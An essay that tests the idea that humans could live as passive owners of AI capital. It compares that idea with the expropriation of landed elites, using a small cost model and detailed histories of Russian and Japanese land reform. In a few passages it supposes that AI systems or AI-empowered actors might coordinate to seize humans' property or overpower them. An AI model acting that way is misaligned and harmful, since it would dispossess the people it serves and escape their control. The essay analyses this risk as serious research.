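# Expropriated landed elites and human owners of AI capital: how far the comparison holds

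## The claim that humans could live on AI capital, and the objection from land reform

Some economists and writers on artificial intelligence expect that AI systems and robots will eventually do nearly all productive work and that humans will live on income from property. In such an *AI economy*, human labour would earn little, because a machine could do the same job for less than it costs to feed a person. People would live on *AI capital*, meaning AI systems, the computers, robots and power plants they run on, and shares in the firms that own these. A *passive owner* receives income from property without working or managing it. On this view, most of humanity could become passive owners and securely remain so for as long as the law protects what they own.

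One objection to the claim that humans could live on AI capital is that legal ownership did not protect landlords from losing their farmland, so it is hard to see why it would protect humans who own shares and do not work. For centuries, the top class in most agricultural societies was a *landed elite*, a small group that owned much of the country's farmland and lived mainly on rent or on others' labour. Many of these families lost their estates in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. In some cases peasants seized the fields. In others a government carried out a *land reform*, a programme that transfers farmland from large owners to those who work it, with or without payment. The reform was also an *expropriation* if the owners were unwilling and received nothing, or far less than the land was worth.

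Landlords were few and faced a large working population, whereas in an AI economy the idle owners may be the majority and the workers would be machines. Whoever carries out an expropriation, here called the *taker*, might be the AI systems themselves or an *AI-empowered actor*, meaning a government, firm or small group of people that gets its force and administration from AI systems. It is hard to settle in the abstract whether this leaves human owners safer or less safe than landlords were, but we can test the question on five historical cases: Russia after 1917, Japan under American occupation, Peru in 1969, Ireland between 1870 and 1923, and South Africa since 1913.

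### Three versions of the claim

The best-known version of the claim that humans could live on AI capital is in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), a post by Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, on his blog Overcoming Bias. He asks the reader to imagine having to move to another country. Someone with skills to sell would look for a place that values them, while a retiree would care more about cheap goods, good company and safety from theft. Hanson thinks that in the early period of capable robots, humans will be like the worker, because they will still want productive partners. Once robots far surpass people, humans will be more like the retiree, with little to offer, and will mostly need robots that are "law-abiding enough to respect our property rights". He argues that if the robots keep the peace with humans under the same law they use among themselves, human "retirement income"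 should buy a comfortable, though not central, place in a very rich world.

Hanson's claim that humans could live on AI capital does not depend on kindness. In *Retiring Humans* he describes a talk to about 70 retired people, many of whom thought that only empathy stops everyone else from killing retirees and taking their things. He believes there are also economic reasons, which people find hard to appreciate. *Seek Peace, Not Values* argues that because interest rates have long been high and wages are far above subsistence, modest savings now could support many descendants if property rights are secure later. On Econlib in 2011, the economist Bryan Caplan summed up a conversation with Hanson as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots". Julian Simon expected living standards to keep rising, while Thomas Malthus expected population growth to hold wages at subsistence. In this scenario, intelligent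 machines are cheap to make, so wages for both humans and robots would fall to what a robot needs to keep running. Robots would have only their wages, but humans would also have land, capital and vast numbers of robots.

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts an interview podcast about AI, also compares humans with the old, but the income he has in mind comes from taxes. In the opening post of a series called *Classical Liberal AGI*, he notes that an American with a six-figure salary pays roughly 20 per cent of it to old people. Hardly anyone would do this voluntarily for a stranger of seventy, but workers pay because becoming an outlaw or leaving the country where their business is doing well would be worse. AI systems might support humans for the same reason, though Patel expects them to defect or move away if the tax rate were 99 per cent.

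Hanson's retirees hold titles to property, while Patel's can also draw on a tax that somebody must keep voting for. Patel acknowledges that humanity's whole stake in the future depends on the present system of laws, contracts and property rights surviving. A reader commented on the post that groups that lost all their economic power but kept their political power seem rare or nonexistent, citing the European aristocracy. The comparison with pensioners is also weak because American retirees vote in large numbers and the workers who support them expect to grow old, and it is far from clear that either fact would have a counterpart among AI systems.

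The third version is conditional and draws most on economics. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, start from Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past, because capital and labour have been complements. A worker with two hands gains little from a third hammer, so when owners accumulate hammers, the income from each one falls and wages rise. If the stock of capital doubles and the income per unit falls by more than half, owners as a group end up with less. In the developed world, capital's share of national income has varied between 20 and 40 per cent, with no lasting rise towards 100 per cent.

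Robots that could do any job would remove this constraint. A new robot needs no human to work with it, so it remains just as useful as the number of robots grows, and "the share of total income paid to robot-owners will rise to 1".

That gives owners nearly everything, provided they remain the owners. *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz's reply to the essay, lists premises the essay leaves unstated, including that humans go on holding most of the capital, that they can still make sensible investment decisions when machines outthink them, and that everyone respects private property indefinitely and at unlimited scale. He writes that the conclusion follows as basic maths if all the premises are granted, but he objects to granting them.

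In a June 2026 interview with Patel, Trammell called the effect of full automation on capital's overall share ambiguous. People might get enough of machine-made goods so quickly that they spend most of their money on things they want from a human, such as a ballerina's performance, which would keep wages up. He still expects capital's share to grow, because new kinds of machine-made goods keep appearing. He suggests that a Mongolian of the distant past might have wrongly guessed that richer descendants would tire of yurts and yogurt and spend everything on singers.

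Being able to sell one's work matters for security as well as income. People whose work still sells have *leverage*, the ability to make others worse off by withholding work, voting, fighting or refusing to obey. Under full automation, withholding work would no longer give people leverage, and the other means might not either.

### The objection, step by step

Critics of the claim usually make the historical point in a sentence or two. Mowshowitz thinks AI systems might coordinate to take human property while respecting each other's, and says that this has commonly happened to groups with much wealth and little power. Oliver Habryka, whom he quotes, says of the idea that property survives changes of this size that it "certainly hasn't been historically". Neither goes through cases. With land reform supplying them, the argument looks like this:

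1. Landlords who lived on rent became dispensable to production. Tenants and labourers could grow the crops without them.
2. Other people gained the power to take the land.
3. Those who took it lost little by doing so.
4. Human owners of AI capital will be in the same position: production will not need them, others will be able to overpower them, and taking their property will cost the taker little.

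Therefore someone will probably expropriate human owners too.

The conclusion follows only if landlords lost their land *because* they were dispensable, weak and easy to dispossess. If the real cause was something else, such as a lost war or a foreign occupier with its own plans, then humans' likeness to landlords in those three respects is weak evidence that they would be dispossessed too. The fourth premise also combines three forecasts, and one could be true without the others. Humans might be useless to production and still be hard to dispossess.

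The aristocracy's decline during industrialisation is often confused with its expropriation through land reform. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Beren (2024) describes the hope for a leisured humanity as a plan to become an aristocracy above a productive AI population, and observes that real aristocracies faded within 100 to 200 years of industrialisation, in many countries peacefully. Aristocrats entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and control of politics. But their capital was land, while the growth was in factories, railways and canals, where newcomers could build fortunes by taking small loans and reinvesting their profits.

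Beren also calculates that if even 1 per cent of new value goes to newcomers in each round of growth, the original owners' share shrinks geometrically. At that rate they would hold about 37 per cent after a hundred rounds. Beren thinks incumbents in fact capture less than half of new value, and at one half they would hold under 1 per cent after seven rounds. This happens without anyone seizing their property. The owners may be richer than ever in absolute terms, and Beren expects that humans would be, for a while at least, but they lose their weight in the economy and, over time, their influence.

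Dilution and seizure need separate evidence, since a family that sold its estate at a fair price and slowly dropped out of the upper class is an example only of dilution. Dilution also affects the risk of seizure. When owners' share has become very small, there is less to gain from seizing their property relative to everything else in the economy, but they may also have fewer means of protecting it.

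The comparison also depends on which landlords one counts. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of Beren's essay, one reader objects that the heirs of Europe's nobility are still very rich on average, so the example supports the opposite conclusion. Another cites the French royals, the Ottoman caliphate and the Qing dynasty, and replies that people notice the royals who made it. Nobody in the exchange has figures on what became of the typical landowning family, which would settle the matter. The objection from land reform has a similar selection problem, because a list of land reforms includes only the landlords who lost. South Africa is therefore a useful case to include, since a propertied minority there gave up political power and kept most of its land.

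### Six points of comparison

Peru and an AI economy are so different that they can be compared only by asking the same questions about each. The objection depends on six points.

1. **Relative numbers.** How many owners are there, and how many people without property face them? One of the LessWrong commenters, quoting Wikipedia, gives 3 to 4 million nobles in eighteenth-century Europe out of 170 to 190 million people, or around 2 per cent. Nobles and landlords were not quite the same people, but the order of magnitude is right for a landed elite. Idle humans could be nearly everybody, though a small minority of them may hold most of the AI capital.

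2. **Who holds force.** A landlord's protection came from soldiers and policemen, many of them from the same villages as his tenants, and it lasted only while they obeyed. Trammell and Patel point out that a state or ruling elite with a robotic army could put down revolutions without any popular support. That could protect owners, or it could put them at the mercy of whoever commands the robots.

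3. **Whether production continues without the owner.** This is what "dispensable" means in practice, and it can vary within one country. A landlord who supplies seed, credit and drainage is harder to do without than one who collects rent from a distant city. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* extends the worry to everyone: AI that replaces labour weakens a society's incentives to care about people at all. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI able to do most of what humans can.)

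4. **Who takes, and why.** Peasants want land to farm. An army officer may want to break a class that he blames for his country's weakness, and a government may want votes. The motive decides what the taker would settle for, and whether a bargain was ever possible.

5. **Whether the taking spreads.** Under *selective expropriation* one class of owners loses its property while other owners' property stays secure. If factory owners are confident that a reform will stop at farmland, they have little reason to defend the landlords and no reason to stop investing.

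6. **What owners receive.** Payment ranges from nothing, through bonds that inflation then eats, to something near the market price. An owner who gets the full price has lost a position in society but not a fortune.

### What a taker gains and loses

A small model, built for this comparison with invented numbers, illustrates how these points affect each other. None of the writers above uses it.

A taker gains the value of the property, V, and bears three costs. D is the output that disappears along with the owner. F is the cost of overcoming resistance, anything from lawsuits to war. S is the damage that follows when other owners fear that their turn is next and so stop investing, hide their wealth or move it abroad. Taking pays if

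V > D + F + S.

Assadi illustrates the last and least familiar term in *The case for AI property rights* with Alaska, where everything apart from federal property is worth about $1 trillion. The other forty-nine states could change the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a civil war. Affection for Alaskans explains part of their restraint, but Assadi argues that the biggest reason is that total expropriation would wreck trust in property and the economy with it, so S outweighs V in the model.

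Here are three kinds of property, each worth 100 to a taker:

| Property | V | D | F | S | Total cost | Net gain from taking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenanted estate | 100 | 5 | 20 | 10 | 35 | 65 |
| Owner-run factory | 100 | 60 | 20 | 30 | 110 | −10 |
| Passively held AI shares | 100 | near 0 | disputed | disputed | F + S | 100 − (F + S) |

On the estate, tenants already decide what to sow and when to harvest, so the fields produce almost as much after the landlord has gone. The factory owner buys the materials, knows the customers and keeps the machines running, so D is higher for the factory. S is higher too, because other manufacturers identify with him, but most of his protection comes from D. If a hired manager could do his job and D fell from 60 to 5, the total cost would be 55, and taking the factory would bring a net gain of 45.

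In this model, a taker pays owners no more than the payment saves it by calming them or reassuring everyone else. For the estate, F and S total 30, so the taker would offer the landlord at most 30 for land worth 100. A landlord who gets more has some protection that is missing from the model, such as a court that can enforce a higher payment or an outside government that funds the compensation.

The model also assumes a single taker who bears every loss, whereas peasants who divide up an estate do not bear the loss if their government then cannot get foreign loans. Takers also do not always weigh gains against losses. Assadi argues that President Andrew Jackson's removal of the Cherokees from their land, which he attributes partly to racist ideology, was a net loss even for the United States, because other tribes then had little reason to take its offers seriously. The inequality therefore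 identifies property that is tempting to take, but it cannot predict when somebody will take it, or when somebody will take property at a loss.

With AI shares, D almost disappears. The passive shareholder neither works in the data centre nor manages it, so the machines run the same after the shares change hands. Beren notes that even shareholders' formal influence is slight, because managers know far more about the firm and have more reason to attend to it. Trammell and Patel go further and describe an economy in which the state owns all the capital but leaves its use to competing AI entrepreneurs, who keep experimenting and responding to prices. The one complication is that, in an economy that grows by adding machines, a taker who spends what the old owners would have reinvested slows growth. The taker can avoid this by reinvesting at the same rate.

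This leaves human owners in the landlord's position, or a slightly worse one. Taking the shares yields a net gain of 70 with the estate's values for F and S, and 50 with the factory's. Owners are safe only if F and S together exceed the full value of what they own.

How large F could be depends on what idle people can still do. Trammell and Patel distinguish being "necessary for production" from being "sufficient for destruction". They argue that many people may keep the power to destroy after losing the power to produce, and that this may be enough for them to demand a say in how governments write laws and share out resources. Their example is an engineered virus. A critical reader replies beneath the essay that viruses mostly endanger humans, so they are less of a threat to a state that relies more on machines. And if the threat did work, a self-interested state would see a large free population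 as a liability and want to reduce it.

The reply is persuasive about viruses but less so about sabotage. In episode 48 of his podcast AXRP, with Assadi as guest, Filan (2026) suggests that the more valuable the AI systems' possessions are, the easier it is for humans to destroy something valuable, but concedes that the AI systems might be far better at security. V grows with the economy, and people's capacity to do damage may not keep up, which would leave the owners less protected. S is more likely to keep up, because it rises with the wealth of everyone else who would suffer from a collapse of trust.

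Assadi and Filan disagree about S. Assadi holds that robbing people who do nothing but own would still alarm all other owners, including AI systems. Filan sees an obvious line between people who do useful work and people who do none, and thinks the first group could take the property of the second without fearing for themselves. Trammell and Patel, who want to tax capital heavily, unintentionally lend Filan some support. They suggest that because people regard income from capital, especially inherited capital, as less deserved than wages, a government could perhaps equalise it radically without setting a precedent for wider violations of personal rights. If they are right, S is low for the kind of property that idle humans would have to live on.

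## Russia, 1917 to 1933: a majority takes the land and then loses it

Russian peasants took the estates of the landed elite in 1917 and 1918. Between 1929 and 1933 the Soviet state took the peasants' own land and livestock. Peasants were about four-fifths of the population both times, so being in the majority was not enough to keep their property.

### The landlords before 1917

Nafziger and Lindert (2012) estimate in *Russian Inequality on the Eve of Revolution* that nobles made up 1.5 per cent of the population of European Russia in 1913 and peasants 79.3 per cent. Around 1904 only a third of noble households, some 88,000, owned rural land, so most nobles had no estate to lose. There were about 175 peasant households for each of these landowning noble households, but the noble landowners received 61 per cent of the rent from individually owned rural land.

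Incomes in Russia were not unusually unequal for the time. Nafziger and Lindert estimate that the richest 1 per cent of households received 13.5 per cent of all income in 1904, compared with 27 per cent in Sweden in 1903. Swedish landowners kept their estates, so income inequality alone does not explain why Russian landowners lost theirs.

Nobles had also been selling land for fifty years. In 47 provinces, their holdings fell from 87.2 million desiatins (about 2.7 acres each) in 1862 to 43.2 million in 1911, according to *Management of Agricultural Estates in Tsarist Russia* (Crisp, 1978). Peasants were the main net buyers, and their share of privately owned land rose from 6 per cent in 1877 to 30 per cent in 1911. They also farmed the allotments assigned to them when serfdom ended in 1861, which covered more than a third of European Russia.

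In most villages a commune held the allotments jointly and could redivide them among households. *Statistics on the Russian Land Commune, 1905–1917* gives the share of peasants in communes in 1905 as 77 per cent. The share that had left by 1917 is disputed, with some estimates as high as 41 per cent. Where the commune survived, it already decided who farmed which field and could do the same with a landlord's fields.

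Whether farming needed the landlord depended on the estate. Crisp describes owners of large estates who let much of their land to peasants in small parcels on short leases, though after 1900 they increasingly farmed it themselves. Owners of medium-sized estates more often ran their own farms, and in many areas they seem to have been the mainstay of commercial grain growing. She warns that the evidence on medium estates is scattered and impressionistic.

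The landed elite had political power far out of proportion to its numbers. *The Politics of Rural Russia 1905–1914* describes about 30,000 noble families who ran local government and on whom the tsar's officials relied almost everywhere outside the provincial capitals. A new electoral law in June 1907 strengthened their hold on the national parliament and left them better able to block the government's reforms than at any time since the late eighteenth century. But they had no soldiers of their own, and ten years later they had lost their land and their power.

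### How the villages took the estates

Peasants had also attacked estates on a large scale in 1905–07. They were as numerous then and had many of the same grievances, but most of the army obeyed orders and put the risings down.

In February 1917 the garrison of Petrograd, the capital, refused to keep firing on crowds and joined them, and the tsar abdicated. The Provisional Government that replaced him dismissed the provincial governors and dissolved the old police, leaving improvised local militias to keep order in the countryside. Soldiers elected committees that argued with their officers. Most soldiers were peasants, and Jacobin's *The 1917 Peasant Revolutions* (2017) describes them as armed peasants in uniform who made and broke political power. A landlord who asked for troops might get none, or might get men who sided with the village.

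Villagers often began by cutting timber in the landlord's forest, grazing animals on his meadows, or driving away the prisoners of war and refugees who worked his fields. If nobody stopped them, they might go on to take his tools and harvest, and then the estate itself.

Finkel, Gehlbach and Kofanov (2017), in *(Good) Land and Freedom (for Former Serfs)*, examined where this happened most, using two counts of peasant disturbances in the fifty provinces of European Russia. The first comes from the Provisional Government's militia bulletins for March to September 1917, which relied mainly on reports from local commissars and private persons, usually the victims. The second, by the Soviet historian Aleksandr Maliavskii, adds October and uses regional studies and archives to update the figures for 32 provinces. The average province had 3 disturbances per 100,000 rural residents on the first count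 and 13 on the second, so the true scale is very uncertain. The counts also match only moderately on which provinces had the most disturbances, with a correlation of 0.52.

The researchers compared these rates with each province's soil fertility and the share of its rural people who were serfs in 1858. Their regressions allowed for German occupation and for likely similarities between neighbouring provinces. Unrest was higher where the soil was better and where serfdom had been more common. On the government's count, an increase of one standard deviation in either was associated with about a third of a standard deviation more disturbances. This implies that a province where nine-tenths of rural people had been serfs would have nearly three more disturbances per 100,000 residents than a province with no serfs, a difference almost as large as the average province's total. The pattern is fairly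 robust, though soil and serfdom each lost statistical significance in one of the six regressions.

The result for soil fits the model in the previous section, since better land is worth more to whoever takes it. The link with serfdom is harder to interpret, because it could reflect old resentment, current quarrels over access, or both. Former serfs and their children may have hated a particular landlord family, while peasants who had belonged to the state had no such target and tended to wait for a reform. But emancipation had also left landlords' fields mixed with peasants' fields and made villagers pay for pasture and woods they used to share.

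Soil and the history of serfdom did not change between 1913 and 1917, so they can help explain where peasants rose but not why they succeeded in 1917. The better explanation for their success is that the cost of overcoming resistance (F in the model) had fallen to almost nothing in much of the country.

The Bolsheviks seized power in Petrograd with few supporters in the villages. They would have preferred the state to take the estates, but they had not opposed the peasants' seizures, and Lenin saw a chance to win the peasants over. Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *The Peasant Revolution* dates his Decree on Land to 8 November 1917. The decree transferred the landed estates to local land committees without compensating the landlords. In many places it legalised what villagers had already done, and it encouraged other villagers to follow. Soldiers who deserted and walked home, often with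 their rifles, made it even less likely that anyone would stop the seizures.

By 1920 peasants farmed nearly all the agricultural land. The average household gained only a little, because peasants had already been farming most of the land. Some former landlords stayed on with a plot the size of a peasant's. Communes forced many peasants who had set up separate farms to return their land to the common pool, so small owners lost property as well as large ones. The decree abolished all private ownership of land, so peasants could use the estates but did not own them.

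### From estates to factories and grain

As well as expropriating the landlords, the new government nationalised the banks in December 1917, cancelled the state's debts early in 1918 and decreed the nationalisation of large-scale industry that June. It sent armed detachments to the villages for grain, and from January 1919 it set each province a quota to hand over. These policies, together with a ban on most private trade, became known as War Communism.

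The best figures on output come from *Great War, Civil War, and Recovery* (Markevich and Harrison, 2011), which reconstructs national income year by year at 1913 prices. The table shows its estimates for the territory of the interwar Soviet Union as percentages of the 1913 level.

| Year | National income | Agriculture | Large-scale industry | Small-scale industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1917 | 82 | 80 | 73 | 78 |
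| 1918 | 50 | 61 | 31 | 73 |
| 1919 | 43 | 53 | 17 | 49 |
| 1920 | 42 | 50 | 17 | 44 |
| 1921 | 38 | 45 | 16 | 49 |

National income fell by 18 per cent over four years of world war and revolution, then by another 39 per cent between 1917 and 1918. About a fifth of the second fall is an effect of the accounting, because national income includes the services of soldiers and the old army had gone home. The civilian economy still shrank by a third that year.

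Markevich and Harrison think that confiscation and rule by decree did more damage than the fighting. Output fell fastest before 1919, the year of the heaviest fighting between the Bolsheviks' Red Army and its White opponents, and the decline was concentrated in the sectors the state was nationalising. By their figures, large-scale industry lost 57 per cent of its output between 1917 and 1918, while small workshops, most of which the state did not nationalise until later, lost only 6 per cent.

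The comparison is imperfect, though, because big factories had depended on war orders, which stopped when Russia left the war. They also needed coal and materials that came by rail, and transport fell by nearly three-quarters in the same year. Many would have closed under any owner. Markevich and Harrison also describe 1918 as the worst-documented year of the whole period. Confiscation probably did more harm than combat, but nobody can say precisely how much of the collapse it caused.

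In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Assadi attributes an 80 per cent fall in industrial output to the confiscation of property. That is close to the figure for large-scale industry between 1913 and 1921. But large-scale industry had already lost more than a quarter of its output by 1917, mostly before the Bolsheviks held power, and small-scale industry fell by only about half. The Russian collapse is good evidence that a general attack on property damages the economy, but weaker evidence about the effects of taking from landlords alone, because the government attacked almost everyone else's property within months.

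Agriculture declined more slowly than large-scale industry, but with worse consequences. The state took whatever grain it considered surplus, so peasants had no reason to grow more than they needed themselves. Bad weather and wartime disruption also reduced harvests. A third very poor harvest in a row brought famine in 1921. Markevich and Harrison count 13 million excess deaths between 1914 and 1923, only one in eight of them on the battlefields of the world war.

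In March 1921, faced with hunger, peasant revolts and a mutiny at the Kronstadt naval base, Lenin began the New Economic Policy, which replaced requisition with a tax and let peasants sell what was left. Peasants' leverage won them these concessions, since the towns could not eat unless peasants chose to grow more food.

The years that followed also showed that Russia could farm without its landlords. By 1927–28 agricultural output was 11 per cent higher than in 1913, although output per person was still 2 per cent lower. But peasants ate more of their harvest and sold less of it than the commercial estates had, and grain exports never came near their pre-war level. Losing the estates therefore made it harder to supply the cities and pay for imports.

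### The state takes the land back

In 1927–28 agriculture provided 45 per cent of national income. Peasants were the majority of the population, and about 25 million peasant households did almost all the farming. Most of them used their own animals and simple tools.

The peasants' conflict with the state began over the price of grain. The government was investing heavily in industry and paid them little for their crops, while the shops had few goods for them to buy. Many kept their grain, fed it to animals or waited for a better price. As Markevich and Harrison describe it, the leadership could then either raise prices or use force. In early 1928 Stalin sent officials and police to confiscate grain, and in late 1929 he moved to full *collectivisation*. Households would have to pool their land, draught animals and equipment in collective farms, which would deliver grain to the state at prices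 the state set.

Officials began the campaign by removing the people most likely to lead a village against it. They called these people *kulaks*, meaning rich peasants, but the word had no fixed definition. Nafziger and Lindert note that in Marxist studies of the countryside, a slightly larger allotment or a few more horses could put a family in this class. A rival school of Russian economists thought such differences mostly reflected a household's stage of life, such as whether it had grown children to work the land. In practice, a neighbour's grudge or outspoken opposition to the collective farm could be enough to get a family labelled kulak.

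In January 1930 the party leadership set quotas for how many kulak families each region was to punish. The political police, the OGPU, shot supposed ringleaders or sent them to camps, and deported other families by train to the far north, the Urals and Siberia. A third group lost their farms but stayed in their home districts on poorer land. Police records for 1930 and 1931 list about 380,000 deported families, or 1.8 million people. Several hundred thousand of them died in exile. The threat also pushed the remaining peasants to join the collective farms, because those who refused could be punished next.

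Once a village's harvest was gathered in one place under an official's watch, the state could take its grain quota before the farmers got their share. State collections rose from about 11 million tonnes in 1928 to nearly 23 million in 1931, although harvests had not grown, and the state exported about 5 million tonnes that year. In August 1932 a new law made theft from collective farms punishable by death or ten years in a camp. When famine came, the government restricted travel out of the worst-hit regions, including Ukraine. Most estimates of the deaths fall between 5 and 8 million.

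Peasants resisted, and the OGPU counted more than 13,000 mass disturbances in 1930, with some 2.5 million participants. Crowds took back their horses and seed, freed arrested neighbours and beat up officials. Women often led, partly because the police were slower to shoot or arrest them. Many families slaughtered their animals rather than hand them over. By 1933 the country had half as many horses as in 1928 and little more than half as many cattle.

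This had an effect for a few months. In March 1930, when more than half of households were enrolled on paper, Stalin published an article blaming overzealous local officials and saying that membership should be voluntary. Peasants left in millions, and by the summer fewer than a quarter of households remained in collective farms. Those who stayed won the right to keep a small plot and usually a cow. But the state resumed collectivization in the autumn. About two-thirds of households were in collective farms by 1933, and over 90 per cent by 1937.

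One explanation for the failure is that the peasants could not coordinate. The police figures average about 180 people per disturbance, roughly one village. In 1930 the OGPU could deal with one village and then move on to the next, and it had already taken away many of the people who might have organised several at once. The villages of 1917 had not coordinated much either, but they did not need to, because no one was coming to stop them.

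Legal title does not explain these outcomes, since landlords had full title to their land and peasants had none, yet both lost it. The country could not feed itself without the peasants, but that did not save them either, because being needed protects owners only if whoever takes their property also suffers when production falls. The lost output, D in the earlier model, was enormous, but the state took its grain first and left the peasants with most of the loss. Withholding work had forced Lenin to retreat in 1921, when the state could not reliably collect the crop. It failed in 1932 because the peasants themselves starved when they grew less food.

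The state still needed people to carry this out. It used OGPU troops, party members from the towns and more than 25,000 factory workers recruited for the campaign, along with poorer villagers who might receive a deported family's house or tools. The leadership was wary of sending the regular army against villages, because it consisted largely of peasant conscripts whose relatives wrote to them about what was happening at home. In 1917 peasant conscripts had been nearly all the force the state had, and when they stopped obeying, the landlords lost their protection. By 1930 the state had enough armed and organised people to overcome the peasant majority without relying on conscripts.

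## Japan, 1946 to 1950: landlords lose their land and other owners recover

After Japan surrendered in August 1945, the American occupation forces ordered its government to take land from landlords. By 1950 the government had bought more than a third of all farmland and sold it to tenants. Private property survived, and within a few years the economy was growing very fast, so Japan is a good test of whether a government can take from one class of owners without ruining the confidence of the rest.

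### Landlords who did not farm

Before the reform, tenants farmed about 46 per cent of Japan's cultivated land. *A Taste of Communists' Own Medicine* (Chiang, Fan and Hsu, 2025) puts the usual rent at 50 to 60 per cent of the crop. According to *Land Reform in Japan* (Grad, 1948), almost all tenants rented scattered plots from several landlords, and a tenant who showed disrespect to one offended them all. Landlords were also the mayors, assemblymen and members of parliament, because they commanded their tenants' votes. In return, custom obliged them to lower the rent after a poor harvest and help their tenants after a failed one.

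Many landlords did little for farming beyond renting out land. The sociologist Ronald Dore's 1959 history of the reform quotes a ministry report on the tenancy disputes that followed the First World War. *The Role of Peasant Organisations in the Japanese Land Reform* (Huizer, 1971) repeats the passage. In the district the report describes, many landlords lived elsewhere and most of the others led "idle and useless lives". One hamlet had twenty-five landlords devoted to the tea ceremony, but only two or three who encouraged their tenants to build compost sheds. When tenants threatened to leave the fields unplanted, some landlords tried farming with machines. They earned less that way than from rent, so they often had to give in to the tenants.

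The war removed most of what was left of the landlord's role. To secure food for the army and the cities, the government ordered tenants to deliver their rent rice to the state, which paid the landlord in cash. In 1943 it paid landlords 47 yen per koku (about 150 kilograms) and tenants 62.50 yen for the rice they sold themselves. By the end of 1945 it was paying tenants 300 yen and landlords only 55. Landlords now had no direct interest in the harvest, and their attention made no difference to what the fields produced. The model's D, the output that would disappear with the owner, was already close to zero before landlords lost their land.

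### From a weak law to a strong one

American planning began before the surrender. In *Land Reform in Japan*, Williamson (1951), a former deputy chief of the Occupation's agriculture division, describes a team of agriculturists in California who spent the spring and summer of 1945 studying Japanese farming and drafting programmes. That October, General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the Occupation, told the prime minister that Japan needed agrarian reform.

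The agriculture ministry drafted a bill that let resident landlords keep three *cho* (a cho is about a hectare). The cabinet raised the limit to five, which cut the land available for sale from 1.5 million cho to 0.95 million. Members of the two dominant parties still asked for exceptions. On 9 December MacArthur ordered the government to present a reform programme by March, and parliament passed the weak bill three weeks later, apparently hoping to satisfy him. The law did not satisfy him, and the government never carried it out. A much stronger law followed in October 1946, after what Grad calls endless conferences with American experts.

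| | Law of December 1945 | Law of October 1946 |
|---|---|---|
| Absentee landlords | Sell everything, but could probably avoid this by starting to farm | Sell everything |
| Resident landlords | Keep 5 cho | Keep 1 cho on average, 4 in Hokkaido |
| Method of sale | Mostly direct negotiation with tenants | Compulsory sale to the government, which resells |
| Time allowed | 5 years | About 2 years |
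| Land expected to change hands | At most 0.95 million cho | About 2 million cho |

The October law distinguished owners more by whether they farmed their land than by how much they owned. People who farmed their own land could usually keep about three cho, and more if the family did the work without hired labour, so a family that worked six cho could keep all six. Absentee owners lost even a single cho, and the law defined absentees strictly. A landlord in the town of Fukaya who owned 40 cho in and around it could keep one cho inside the town limits but lost everything in the surrounding villages, even though one of those villages was closer to his house than some of his land in the town.

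More than 11,000 local land committees carried out the reform. Farmers in each village elected five tenants, three landlords and two owner-cultivators, and the authorities could appoint a few more members. The committees decided which fields the government would buy and who could then buy them, so tenants did not have to bargain with their landlords. Before the law took effect, many landlords had tried to take back land from their tenants, and the ministry estimated that they made 250,000 such demands between August 1945 and June 1946. The committees were supposed to go by who had been farming each field on 23 November 1945, the day newspapers reported the government's plan, but some landlords kept the land they had recovered.

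Japan's Ministry of Agriculture, Forestry and Fisheries, in *Japan's post-war agricultural land reform*, puts the land purchased at 1.74 million hectares, which went to 4.75 million tenants. Williamson gives a higher total for July 1950, 1.93 million hectares (4.76 million acres). The tenanted share of farmland fell from about 46 per cent to about 10 per cent. About 30 million parcels changed owners, but hardly anyone moved house, because most tenants bought the fields they were already farming.

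Far more landlords lost land in Japan than in Russia. The economist Ouchi writes in *The Japanese Land Reform* that some millions of them had depended entirely on rent. That number seems too high, since Grad's figures show only about 375,000 people owning more than three cho in 1940. But Grad's figures also suggest that hundreds of thousands of people let out tiny plots, so millions of owners may well have lost some land. Most of them cannot have belonged to a landed elite in any ordinary sense.

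### How inflation turned a purchase into an expropriation

The government paid for the land, at least nominally. The official price of rice paddy averaged about 760 yen per *tan* (a tenth of a cho), which was 40 times an official rental value from 1938. Landlords also received a subsidy of about 220 yen per tan on part of the land they sold. Williamson says the price was roughly the market price when the government set it. But there was no free market in land, and Grad mentions a Tokyo landlord who secretly sold some land for 8,000 yen per tan.

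The price of land then stayed fixed while other prices soared. Ouchi reports that the official price of 150 kilograms of rice rose from 150 yen in the autumn of 1945 to 4,600 yen in 1949. In 1937 a paddy field had cost nearly nine times the value of its yearly crop. Grad calculates that by 1948 the official price of a field was 6.6 per cent of the value of one year's crop, and Ouchi puts it at around 5 per cent in 1950. Tenants could pay in instalments over decades, but many hardly needed to. The landlords received long-term bonds, which lost value as prices rose.

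Nobody seems to have planned this. Grad thinks the legislators paid little attention to the price because they expected landlords to sabotage the reform, as they had earlier ones. The American experts understood what the price would mean but had no particular sympathy for landlords. When landlords later asked for a higher price, the government refused. Williamson explains that an increase would have been unfair to those who had already sold and would have encouraged others to hold out for another. Landlords also sued, arguing that the reform violated their constitutional property rights, and lost in the Supreme Court in the 1950s.

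Some landlords became destitute. Others still had forests, which the reform did not take, or investments outside farming. Landlord families were also relatively well educated, and many members found professional work or posts in village offices and farmers' cooperatives.

### Whether the tenants' numbers mattered

Tenants had been numerous for decades without getting the land. In 1946 some 3.8 million households, two-thirds of all farm households, rented a significant part of what they farmed. The Japanese Peasant Union, founded in 1922, claimed about 68,000 paying members by 1926, less than 2 per cent of the 1946 figure. It helped tenants bargain for lower rents, but the police often sided with the landlords and jailed and tortured some of the organisers. As in Russia before 1917, a large rural majority could disturb the landlords but not remove them while the state protected them.

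The disputes did influence officials. *The historical basis of the agricultural land reform in Japan* traces how rent reform, first proposed by leaders of tenant disputes, became government policy during the war as the need for food grew. It argues that by the end of the war the government, parliament and the main agricultural association had agreed to end the rights of absentee and large landowners, and only the treatment of resident landlords remained undecided. Chiang and colleagues report that Dore also found support for the core of the 1946 law among parties of both left and right.

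Grad's account of the December law suggests that this agreement was limited. Even without its loopholes, that law would have transferred about half as much land as the October law eventually did. The American army therefore seems to have been responsible for at least half of the transfer, and probably much more, because landlords had strong positions in the bodies that would have carried out the December law. Dore himself thought the reform would have been much harder without the Occupation's determination to enforce it.

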